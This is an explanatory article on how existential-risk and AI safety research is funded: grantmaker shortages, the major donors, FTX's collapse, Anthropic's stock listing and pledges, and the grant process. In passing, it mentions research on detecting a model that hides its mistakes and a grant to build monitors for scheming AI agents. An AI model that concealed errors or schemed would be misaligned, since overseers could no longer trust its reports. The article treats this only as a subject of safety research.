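# Funding and capacity constraints in existential-risk research: grants, compute and project support

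## What existential-risk projects need and how a shortage is identified

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as through a collapse of civilisation from which survivors could never recover. People in the field study engineered pandemics, nuclear war and, above all, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which now receives most of the funding. AI companies, governments and universities pay for part of this work. Most of the rest earns no revenue, so it depends on charitable donations.

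Some researchers work in academic groups, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of Oxford University from 2005 until 2024. Others work at nonprofits or independently, on grants that may last only a few months. The few largest donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Intermediary organisations evaluate proposals, pass donors' money on to researchers, administer it or supply services. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, advises Good Ventures and is the largest funder of AI safety. The much smaller Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, takes donations from the public and makes grants to individuals and small projects.

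Much of the published argument about what the field lacks comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how money and careers can do the most good. The movement's statistics often cover global health and animal welfare too, so they are only a rough guide to what existential-risk research needs.

### From an idea to a paper

Ines, a hypothetical PhD student in computer science, wants to test whether software that reads an AI model's written reasoning can detect when the model is hiding a mistake. Her supervisor's grant pays her to work on something else, so she needs a stipend to spend six months on her own idea, and she applies to a fund for one.

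A grantmaker at the fund, who investigates funding opportunities and recommends grants, has to read Ines's proposal, judge whether anyone would learn anything from the experiment, talk to someone who has worked with her, and write a recommendation. The project needs that decision too. If it comes two months after Ines has had to commit to other work, the project may not go ahead even though the answer was yes.

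Once she has the stipend, she needs compute, meaning processor time for training and running AI models, which researchers usually measure in hours on a graphics processor (GPU-hours). She also needs API credits, which are prepaid access to a company's models over the internet, and hand-checked labels for several thousand of the model's answers. She could spend the autumn checking the labels herself or pay a contractor for six weeks. If she hires a contractor, somebody has to sign the contract, hold the money and answer for how it is spent. Her university could do this, but slowly. Otherwise she needs another legal home for the project, typically a charity willing to receive the grant for her. Finally, an editor could make her paper readable to people outside her specialty.

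Grants have covered most of the items on this list. Examples from EA Funds (2023) include $200,000 for computing and researcher stipends in David Krueger's group at Cambridge, and $50,000 to Shauna Kravec and Nova DasSarma for computing infrastructure and support for safety researchers. Another grant, of $23,544, paid Daniel Filan to make twelve episodes of a research podcast, including hosting, editing and transcription.

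### When one input is the binding constraint

Suppose Ines has her stipend and all the compute she can use, but nobody to label the answers. Doubling her compute would not help her finish the paper. Labelling is the binding constraint, meaning the input that would raise output most if increased, given the current supply of the others.

The same reasoning applies to a whole fund, and a little algebra makes it exact. Let M be the money a fund can give out each month. Let P be the total cost of the good projects that want its money, where "good" means above the funding bar, the lowest expected value per dollar at which the fund will make a grant. Let E be the total cost of the good projects that its grantmakers have time to find and check. Monthly grants, G, cannot exceed any of the three:

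G = min(M, P, E)

A correct diagnosis of a shortage can go out of date as soon as somebody acts on it. In an invented example, M is $800,000, P is $1 million and E is $500,000, so the fund gives out $500,000. A donor who added $200,000 a month would only increase the fund's bank balance. One more grantmaker, able to handle another $250,000 of good projects, would raise the total to $750,000. A second would raise E to $1 million, but grants would stop at $800,000 because money would then be the binding constraint.

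Real inputs substitute for one another more than the formula allows. A grantmaker can check less carefully, and money can eventually pay to train people. A shortage is therefore usually defined by comparison. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, counts a cause as short of some kind of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary at market rates.

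Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* credits the writer Vipul Naik with the suggestion that organisations short of talent may simply be paying too little. The suggestion has some merit, but raising pay quickly gets expensive. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* gives the example of an employer with ten equally paid staff who raises salaries by 10% to attract one more person. In fairness, the existing ten get the raise too. Their raises add up to one full old salary, so the new hire costs about twice as much as a colleague used to. Higher pay also cannot shorten training that takes years. In a podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) added that pay cannot make someone care about a research problem, and that inputs are harder to exchange for one another the less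 time there is.

One way to find the binding constraint is to ask people how much of one resource they would give up for another. 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two professors named figures in the millions. Such answers can overstate the case for hiring. An employer may put a huge value on keeping a current employee and still have little reason to recruit, since a hiring round takes staff time and may fail.

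### Money, skilled people and evaluators

A shortage of money and a shortage of evaluators can look the same to an applicant like Ines, since either may lead to a polite refusal. Grantmakers can tell the difference because, when money is short, they have examined projects they like but cannot pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund was in this position in 2023. Lawrence Chan, one of its guest managers, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety applications he had looked at, but the fund was on course to support a much lower proportion.

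Skilled people are in short supply when funding is available but posts stay empty or the proposals received are not good enough. This can happen even when there are many applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It also found a lack of senior researchers to supervise newcomers and of experienced operations managers. "Talent" is therefore a poor name for what is missing, since a field can turn away hundreds of able graduates because it has nobody to manage them.

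A shortage of evaluators leaves both money and plausible projects unused. Applications wait, and funders fall back on applicants they already know. Grantmakers are skilled people too, but their shortage is treated separately here because the lack of one grantmaker can delay pay for dozens of researchers, while the lack of one researcher means losing only that person's research.

80,000 Hours pointed out that an organisation can be short of both money and a certain kind of employee, or of neither. Several organisations in its 2018 survey reported neither shortage. Such organisations may instead lack management capacity or a clear enough idea of what to do next.

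### How opinion about the main shortage changed

At first, hardly anyone doubted that the shortage was of money. The philosopher William MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) recalled that about a dozen people worked in the Centre's first office, an estate agent's basement rented in 2013. Starting salaries were £15,000, and the Centre could pay them at first only because he lent it his life savings of £7,000. Benjamin Todd, another founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that around 2012 an extra $100,000 would have paid four salaries there. Small funds could still run out of money years later. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017) grant report, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supplies researchers with administrative help, requested $50,000,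 but the fund gave it $14,838 because that was all the money it had.

By then Todd had changed his mind about the field as a whole. His November 2015 article, which defined talent gaps, argued that most of the causes effective altruists supported already lacked people more than money. One example was AI safety. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Two university centres had raised large grants and might not find enough good researchers to spend them on. Todd also expected the gap to widen, because Open Philanthropy planned to increase its funding from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions, and he expected no similar growth in the number of trained researchers.

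Readers misunderstood the phrase "talent gap" to mean that any talented person could find a job. By April 2019, 80,000 Hours had added a warning to the article, recommending that people name the specific skill in short supply for a given problem.

The frustration of those job-seekers led to a different diagnosis. *EA is vetting-constrained*, published under the pseudonym EA person on 9 March 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, argued that the movement had too few grantmakers to judge which new organisations deserved support. According to the post, the movement already had billions of dollars, a surplus of capable people, and at least 10 to 20 young organisations that would gladly use the money to hire those people. The evidence was anecdotal. One new organisation approached at least four funders; three deferred to the fourth, which repeatedly postponed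 its decision and admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. The post acknowledged that high standards might explain part of the pattern.

A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports work on building the movement, disagreed in the replies. The fund had just run its first open round and received fewer applications than expected. It financed perhaps a quarter of them, judged about half clearly too weak, and had time to evaluate more. In that area, at least, projects were scarcer than evaluators. A year later the manager reported that this was still true, with about twelve applications a round. Todd took a middle position in the 2020 podcast, saying that the movement's main shortage had shifted from money to people in general, and then to particular skills and the capacity to find, vet, train and manage people.

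*Is effective altruism growing?*, published by 80,000 Hours in July 2021, estimated that roughly $46 billion was committed to effective altruist causes. Of this, $16.5 billion was the wealth of the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Committed funds had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of committed people had recently grown by only 10 to 20% a year. Donors were giving away about $420 million a year, around 1% of the committed funds. Todd, who wrote the article, called this a "funding overhang" and concluded that the movement most needed people who could evaluate grants, run big projects and think of good ways to spend large sums. He warned that his figures were very rough and that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%.

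Todd regretted the term "funding overhang" within months. In an October 2021 talk, *What does the growth of EA mean for our priorities* (Todd, 2021), he said it made grants sound easy to get, just as "talent constrained" had made jobs sound easy to get. Plenty of money was available for projects above the bar, but the bar was high. MacAskill made a similar point in May 2022, at the height of the optimism. He thought spending the new money well would be an enormous challenge, yet the FTX founders' Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applications in its open call.

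FTX collapsed that November, and by the middle of 2023 the common complaint was again a lack of money. The Long-Term Future Fund's report *April 2023* (2023) described how the fund had raised its bar for grants at the end of 2022. The new bar would have excluded 28% of the fund's grants from earlier that year. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending. That same month, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth wrote in *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now* (2023) that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked projects and people to fund, but within the past month or two had begun to lack money. He was relaying what he had heard in conversation and did not know whether the change would last.

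*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, an overview from autumn 2023, gave reasons for the funding shortage besides FTX. The field had grown from very roughly 20 full-time technical AI safety researchers at the end of 2016 to 300 in September 2022, and funders had a clearer idea of what was worth funding. Some funders lacked money, while Open Philanthropy, which expected to increase its giving, lacked AI safety staff. Only one of its grantmakers, Ajeya Cotra, worked primarily on technical research.

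The 2026 version of the argument starts from that second kind of funder. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated on 30 March that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world did the job. On 13 May Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving who was recruiting for his own teams, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that dozens of philanthropists hoped to deploy tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that most of this capital depended on a tiny number of advisers. The sums involved had grown. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donations to the field in 2017 at around $9 million, against more than $400 million from Coefficient Giving alone in 2025 and a planned $1 billion or more in 2026. Muehlhauser's other reason was that his teams increasingly identify a gap, search for a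 founder and help build the organisation to fill it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging incoming proposals.

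## Where the money comes from and how steady it is

One couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies most of the money that Coefficient Giving directs to AI safety. They have given away over $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the foundation has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient Giving to investigate grants. A researcher's chance of getting another stipend next year therefore depends partly on the couple's wealth and priorities. Newer donors could reduce that dependence, but much of their wealth is in shares of AI companies, whose price can change by a third within a week.

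### The main funders of AI safety

The table lists approximate donations to AI safety. It leaves out government schemes, such as the UK's Alignment Project, and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Its own plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Estimate from the first half of the year |
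| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate of one part of a larger budget |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Plan stated in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of an announced range, $20M to $40M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Estimate for its first year |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M | Double the first half of the year |
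| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M | Planned tenfold increase on $400,000 |

Longview designs giving strategies for wealthy donors and also runs its own funds. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit interested in the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. Tallinn pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. The fund chooses them through its S-process, which combines several evaluators' judgements. Lightcone Commons, new in 2026, uses the same method. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly supports academics. Manifund is a website where individual regrantors choose projects in public, and BlueDot trains newcomers to the field.

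Some of the 2026 figures are little better than guesses. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and the 2026 estimate is twice that increase. It would be far too high if the increase included one unusually large gift in the spring. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes. An estimated $250 million of that is for what it calls AI resilience, which includes cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money concerns existential risk.

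The columns add up to about $540 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 74% to 56%, even though its giving more than doubles. These sums count some money twice, because Coefficient Giving is a donor to BlueDot, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The overlaps are small compared with the totals. The table also leaves out two funds that are small by the same measure. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised about $30 million over three years, and the Long-Term Future Fund now gives roughly $3 million a year.

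Even the largest figure, $400 million, depends on what one counts. It is the sum of Coefficient Giving's public grants from two funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. The organisation then committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. But grantees' spending rises more slowly than these totals, because commitments can cover several years. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will last three years.

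Funders' plans can also change quickly. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, since staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. By autumn, its AI giving was on course to almost triple.

AI companies have also pooled money for outside researchers, on a much smaller scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. It had a little over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million, out of over 100 applicants. One of them, Apollo Research, received a grant to build monitors for scheming by AI agents. The Meridian Institute ran the fund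 until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, which the four companies founded, then took over the fund and decided to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

### Biological and nuclear risk

Work on engineered pandemics receives much less philanthropic money than AI safety, though the amount is growing about as fast. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by autumn 2026. Its programme concentrates on protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that limit the spread of pathogens, detection systems that don't need a target pathogen specified in advance, and medical treatments that scientists can develop quickly. AI funders also pay for some biosecurity work. The OpenAI Foundation includes it in AI resilience, and several AI Safety Fund grants went to research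 on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

Nuclear policy groups have lost their largest private donor, the MacArthur Foundation, which had supported work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. All foundations together gave the field only about $50 million a year. In 2021, MacArthur announced that it would leave, after an outside evaluation found no clear path to its programme's main goal, which concerned material usable in weapons. Its final grants were due to last until about the end of 2023.

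No funder fully replaced MacArthur. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and started a smaller fund for nuclear weapons policy. Nuclear security is not one of Good Ventures' main causes, apparently because extra money seemed to do less good there than in AI safety. MacArthur did give its grantees a couple of years' notice, which is enough time for a think tank to look for other donors or shrink gradually. A think tank that loses a grant without warning may miss its next payroll.

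### Dependence on Good Ventures

At the start of 2025, by rough estimates, Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. Coefficient Giving has been trying to broaden its own donor base. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, more than twice the previous year's amount but still only about a fifth of its total across all causes. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, still expected Good Ventures alone to provide about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026.

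A donor this large can close off a line of work by losing interest in it. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and organisations linked to the rationalist community. That community is an online movement devoted to clear reasoning, and it helped to start AI safety research. The organisations that lost funding included the website LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest in the field. Many think tanks outside the United States also avoided Good Ventures' money because they did not want to seem under American influence.

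These organisations could still apply elsewhere, but the other donors together held perhaps a quarter of the available money. In one Survival and Flourishing Fund round, the funding bar for them was an estimated 1.5 to 3 times as high as for groups that Good Ventures would support. Good Ventures may have been right about all these exclusions, but if it was wrong about one, few other donors had enough money to correct the mistake.

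The law limits what Good Ventures can fund, whatever its preferences. It is a private foundation, and American private foundations may not pay for political campaigns. They also face a 20% tax on money they spend on lobbying, which rises to 100% if they do not correct the mistake. A foundation can still give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, if the grant is not earmarked for lobbying. It can also fund a specific project up to the cost of the non-lobbying part. If a charity expects to spend $20,000 of a $100,000 AI regulation project on lobbying, a foundation can safely contribute up to $80,000.

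The remaining $20,000 has to come from someone else, such as an individual giving personal money without a tax deduction. Most of the budget of a social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4), also has to come from elsewhere. Such a group may lobby without limit in pursuit of its mission, but a private foundation can fund only its charitable work and must monitor how the group spends the grant.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving said it could typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Part of the reason is that outside donors can fund good opportunities that Good Ventures declines, such as some conservative policy groups. Policy organisations also gain influence from having suitable backers, as when a group working on European law has visibly European donors. Coefficient Giving added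 that independent funders can correct its mistakes. It had been slow to expand its technical safety grants, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making some.

Another reason is that many grantees want only a minority of their income to come from Good Ventures. If a group insists on at least half from elsewhere, each outside dollar allows it to accept another dollar from Good Ventures. How much this is worth depends on how good the group is. Let the value of a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant be 1, and let the value of a dollar to the group be v. An outside dollar brings the group two dollars, worth 2v, but Good Ventures has to take its dollar from a marginal grant, which loses 1. The net value of the outside dollar is

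2v − 1

When v is 1, the match adds nothing, because Good Ventures' money would have done as much good elsewhere. When v is 1.5, the outside dollar is worth 2, and when v is 3, it is worth 5. On this reasoning alone, Coefficient Giving's range would require groups to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as its marginal grant. That is plausible for a few strong organisations but hardly for the whole field.

Coefficient Giving published the range without a calculation, while it was recruiting donors to advise. It also argued that the field as a whole was too small. Philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, which Coefficient Giving put at about 20 times their giving to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024, about as much as or more than the funders in the table gave a year later. The totals, and any estimate of Good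 Ventures' share, evidently depend a good deal on what people include.

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022, the field seemed to have a second donor on the scale of Good Ventures. The founders of FTX launched the Future Fund that February and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. The fund held an open call, gave budgets to regrantors who could recommend grants to people they knew, and had its staff seek out some large grants themselves. It had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million by the end of June, and its commitments had reached about $160 million by September. That was nearly as much as Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in all of 2024, although the Future Fund also supported biosecurity and other causes.

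FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, after it could not pay customers who tried to withdraw their deposits. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Some recipients had left jobs, hired staff or signed leases, relying on those promises.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, those managing its affairs can try to recover, or "claw back", certain payments it made before filing, so that creditors share the losses more fairly. Payments that gave one creditor an advantage are generally at risk if the company made them in the 90 days before filing. For gifts made while the company was insolvent, or as part of a fraud, the period is two years or more. A charity that had done nothing wrong could therefore have to repay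 a grant it had already spent, and cautious grantees stopped using the money they still had.

The largest repayment in the movement came from Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. It agreed to pay FTX's estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety nonprofit, returned a $1.25 million grant. Other grantees hired lawyers and spent months negotiating.

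The loss of the Future Fund also hurt people who had never applied to it. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost money, but it also paused most new commitments in its existential-risk programmes while it decided how much to raise its bar for funding. Some projects existed only because of the Future Fund, so more projects were now competing for less money. When a donor enters and leaves a field within a year, the field can end up with more organisations than the remaining donors can support.

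### Anthropic's stock-market listing

FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. Anthropic has since become the largest potential source of new money for the field. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares began trading the next day.

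Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. They made up 5% of the company's stock at the end of June, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company set up the fund as a wholly owned limited liability company so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Unlike a private foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year.

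About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a programme to pledge shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cited a TechCrunch estimate that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and would attract $53 billion in matching shares. If those figures are right, the average match is about 2.3 to 1, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock must come from longer-serving employees. Other shareholders bear the cost. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, pointed out that Anthropic reported a non-cash expense for its charitable commitments in the figures it showed to prospective investors.

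Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their personal stakes. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, put their combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. But the founders have one less reason than most to keep their stock, since each can give away 98% of it and still help decide how the founders' controlling share is voted.

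To show how much the sums can vary, the table multiplies these numbers by two share prices: the $83 offer price and about $121, the price on 3 December according to a German market report, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). For employees' pledges and the company's match, the numbers of shares are TechCrunch's estimates divided by $95.

| Commitment | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $121 |
|---|---|---|---|
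| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Employees' pledges | about 242 million | $20 billion | $29 billion |
| Company match | about 558 million | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Founders' 80% pledge | about 1,352 million | $112 billion | $164 billion |

At the lower price, the total is about $136 billion without the founders and almost $250 billion with them. At the higher price, it is about $199 billion without them and over $360 billion with them. At the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, the founders' pledge was worth only about $38 billion.

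Both prices come from the first two weeks of trading, when the shares ranged even more widely. They opened at $111.50. In the week of 23 November they fell to $73.85, then recovered to $106.45 on the 30th, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The Public Benefit Fund alone was worth about $40 billion more on 3 December than at that low. It could not have sold its holding at either price, because a sale that large would push the price down.

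Anthropic's board may, at its discretion, add another 2% of the company to the fund each time the company's value increases by 50% above a baseline. The baseline is reportedly the $83 offer price, which would put the first threshold at $124.50. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that the shares reached $123.18 on 3 December, just below that threshold. On the June share count, 2% is about 340 million shares, worth some $42 billion at the threshold. Anthropic has yet to publish the detailed terms.

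Little of this money can move before the spring. Most shareholders, including employees, have agreed to a lockup that bars them from selling for up to 180 days. The 180 days run from the prospectus of 18 November to 17 May 2027, but the lockup ends sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results early enough. The founders' lockup can last 365 days, until 18 November 2027, although they may sell some shares around day 180 and the rest could be released after the third-quarter results. The Public Benefit Fund has not published a timetable for giving anything away.

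### How much might go to existential risk

Almost nothing is certain about the share that existential-risk projects will receive. Anthropic's examples for the Public Benefit Fund were large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It described AI safety research as mostly happening inside the company. The fund may not use any of its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, so it will not fill the gap that the law leaves in Good Ventures' giving.

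Anthropic's other recent gifts are mostly unrelated to existential risk. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. The San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced another $50 million for Bay Area charities. That money goes through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants later.

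The founders have said little about particular causes. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the pledge in a January essay as a response to the concentration of wealth that AI may bring. But he and another founder, Jared Kaplan, have shared an interest in effective charity since they were doctoral students. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report published by AsiaOne, opens with Kaplan's memory of a car journey on which the two discussed how to investigate which causes do the most good. It also quotes the philosopher Peter Singer on the chance to reduce extreme poverty. Animal welfare and global health groups are preparing to ask for money too.

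Employees' pledged shares may take years to reach working charities, because many employees are likely to give through donor-advised funds, which have no required annual payout in the United States. Adam Nash, who heads Daffy, a company that runs such funds, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier generations of rich donors because they already see the technology's effects. He may well be right, though his company benefits if they use its accounts.

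Even a small percentage would matter. If everything except the founders' pledge is worth $136 billion to $199 billion, and donors spend 1% of it on existential risk over ten years, the field would receive $140 million to $200 million a year, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. At 10%, it would receive $1.4 billion to $2 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. Nothing published so far makes either percentage more likely than the other.

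Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expected the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic to create the world's largest charitable organisations, but great wealth does not always lead quickly to large grants. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give away $1 billion in 2026, less than half of one percent of the value of its stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $220 billion that spring.

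Coefficient Giving has told grantees to plan for larger budgets before new donors' money arrives, partly so that they can use it well when it does. This is sensible if the money comes, because organisations need time to hire and expand. If it comes late or goes elsewhere, the field will have higher running costs and will depend on Good Ventures to meet them, a position that proved uncomfortable in the years after FTX collapsed.

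### Whether the new money will favour Anthropic's view of safety

Some critics of the AI industry would be uneasy even if the money did arrive. They expect donors who became rich at Anthropic to share the company's assumptions that researchers can work out how to control highly capable AI within a few years, and that building such systems helps them do it. Such donors would tend to fund technical research, much of it done alongside AI companies, and neglect campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to development. Applicants would adjust their plans to match what gets funded. The critics also think the research could reassure politicians and the public that the companies have the danger under control, which would make a halt less likely.

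One answer is that technical research is worth doing even for someone who doubts it will succeed, so a surplus would be wasteful but not harmful. This doesn't address the concern about false reassurance. Another is that donors can adjust to one another. If Anthropic's employees pay for technical work, its current donors can move their money to lobbying and advocacy, where foundations and donor-advised funds can do little. This would help only if enough of those donors want to fund lobbying and advocacy and can do without the tax deduction.

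Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But a company can support safeguards it is willing to accept and still oppose a halt, so the gift does little to settle the argument.

The existing donors are less independent of Anthropic than the criticism suggests. Moskovitz was an early investor, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, yet his priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and ways to switch AI systems off. So an owner of Anthropic shares can fund work that would restrict the company, though this may be harder for a current employee.

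## The shortage of people who evaluate grants

Wherever the money comes from, somebody has to decide which projects should receive it, and one decision can take weeks or months.

### One grant from first contact to renewal

Suppose Ines's experiment works, and two years later she wants to run a four-person nonprofit that builds monitoring software for AI companies. She needs about $800,000 a year. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, its staff find most recipients themselves, so her first contact might be an email from a grantmaker who has read her paper. If their conversation goes well, the grantmaker writes a short note for a senior colleague, who can reject the proposal before Ines has spent much time on it. Some teams skip this note. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants, which don't need the standard approval. An older account,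 Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, gave the limit for these as 10% of a programme officer's grantmaking.

Ines could also answer an open call if there was one for her subject. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work suggested that applicants spend no more than an hour on an expression of interest, and most could expect a reply within a week. Applicants who passed this stage had to write a full proposal, which took two to six hours, and then wait up to three weeks to learn whether a grantmaker would investigate it.

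A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Large or complicated grants usually take four to six months. The grantmaker asks Ines exactly what she would do, why it would matter, what might go wrong and how she would use grants of different sizes. In the governance call, the grantmakers also considered whether a project would take up other people's time, including their own.

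By this stage the proposal may have changed a good deal. Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, described asking applicants to enlarge one part of a budget and shrink another, suggesting a hire they had not considered, and making the second half of a grant depend on milestones. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, described a larger change. Jason Gross had asked for $10,000 for the compute for one experiment. After several conversations with Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, Mendel gave them $1 million to try something bigger in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software does what it should. They then founded a company, Theorem, and said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations among the startups in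 its training programme, which is evidence of investors' confidence in its prospects but not of whether it has made AI safer.

After the investigation, the grantmaker explains the case for the grant to a manager and senior leaders, who usually decide within a week or two. In 2026 Coefficient Giving simplified this step, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker. Twelve days after first talking to the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he founded, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

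Ines still has to wait for the money, and hiring more grantmakers would not shorten this wait. Coefficient Giving generally recommends a grant to Good Ventures or another partner, which carries out legal checks and pays it. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this point go ahead. In 2024, the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 40 for nonprofits elsewhere, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains some of the difference. For an American charity, staff normally just look up its status in a government database. For a foreign one, they collect its founding documents and compare the names of its leaders with sanctions lists, and the whole process commonly takes 45 to 90 days.

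After payment, the grantmaker usually checks on progress about every six months, by phone or with a form. Some of Coefficient Giving's partners need written reports for legal reasons, but its staff rarely see them and advise grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. Before the grant runs out, a grantmaker investigates again and decides whether to recommend a renewal.

### Passive and active grantmaking

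In passive grantmaking, Ines sends a proposal to a grantmaker, who evaluates it. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker notices that nobody is building good monitoring software, works out what kind of organisation could build it, and persuades Ines to leave her job and start one. Calls for proposals fall in between, since grantmakers choose the subjects and wait for applicants.

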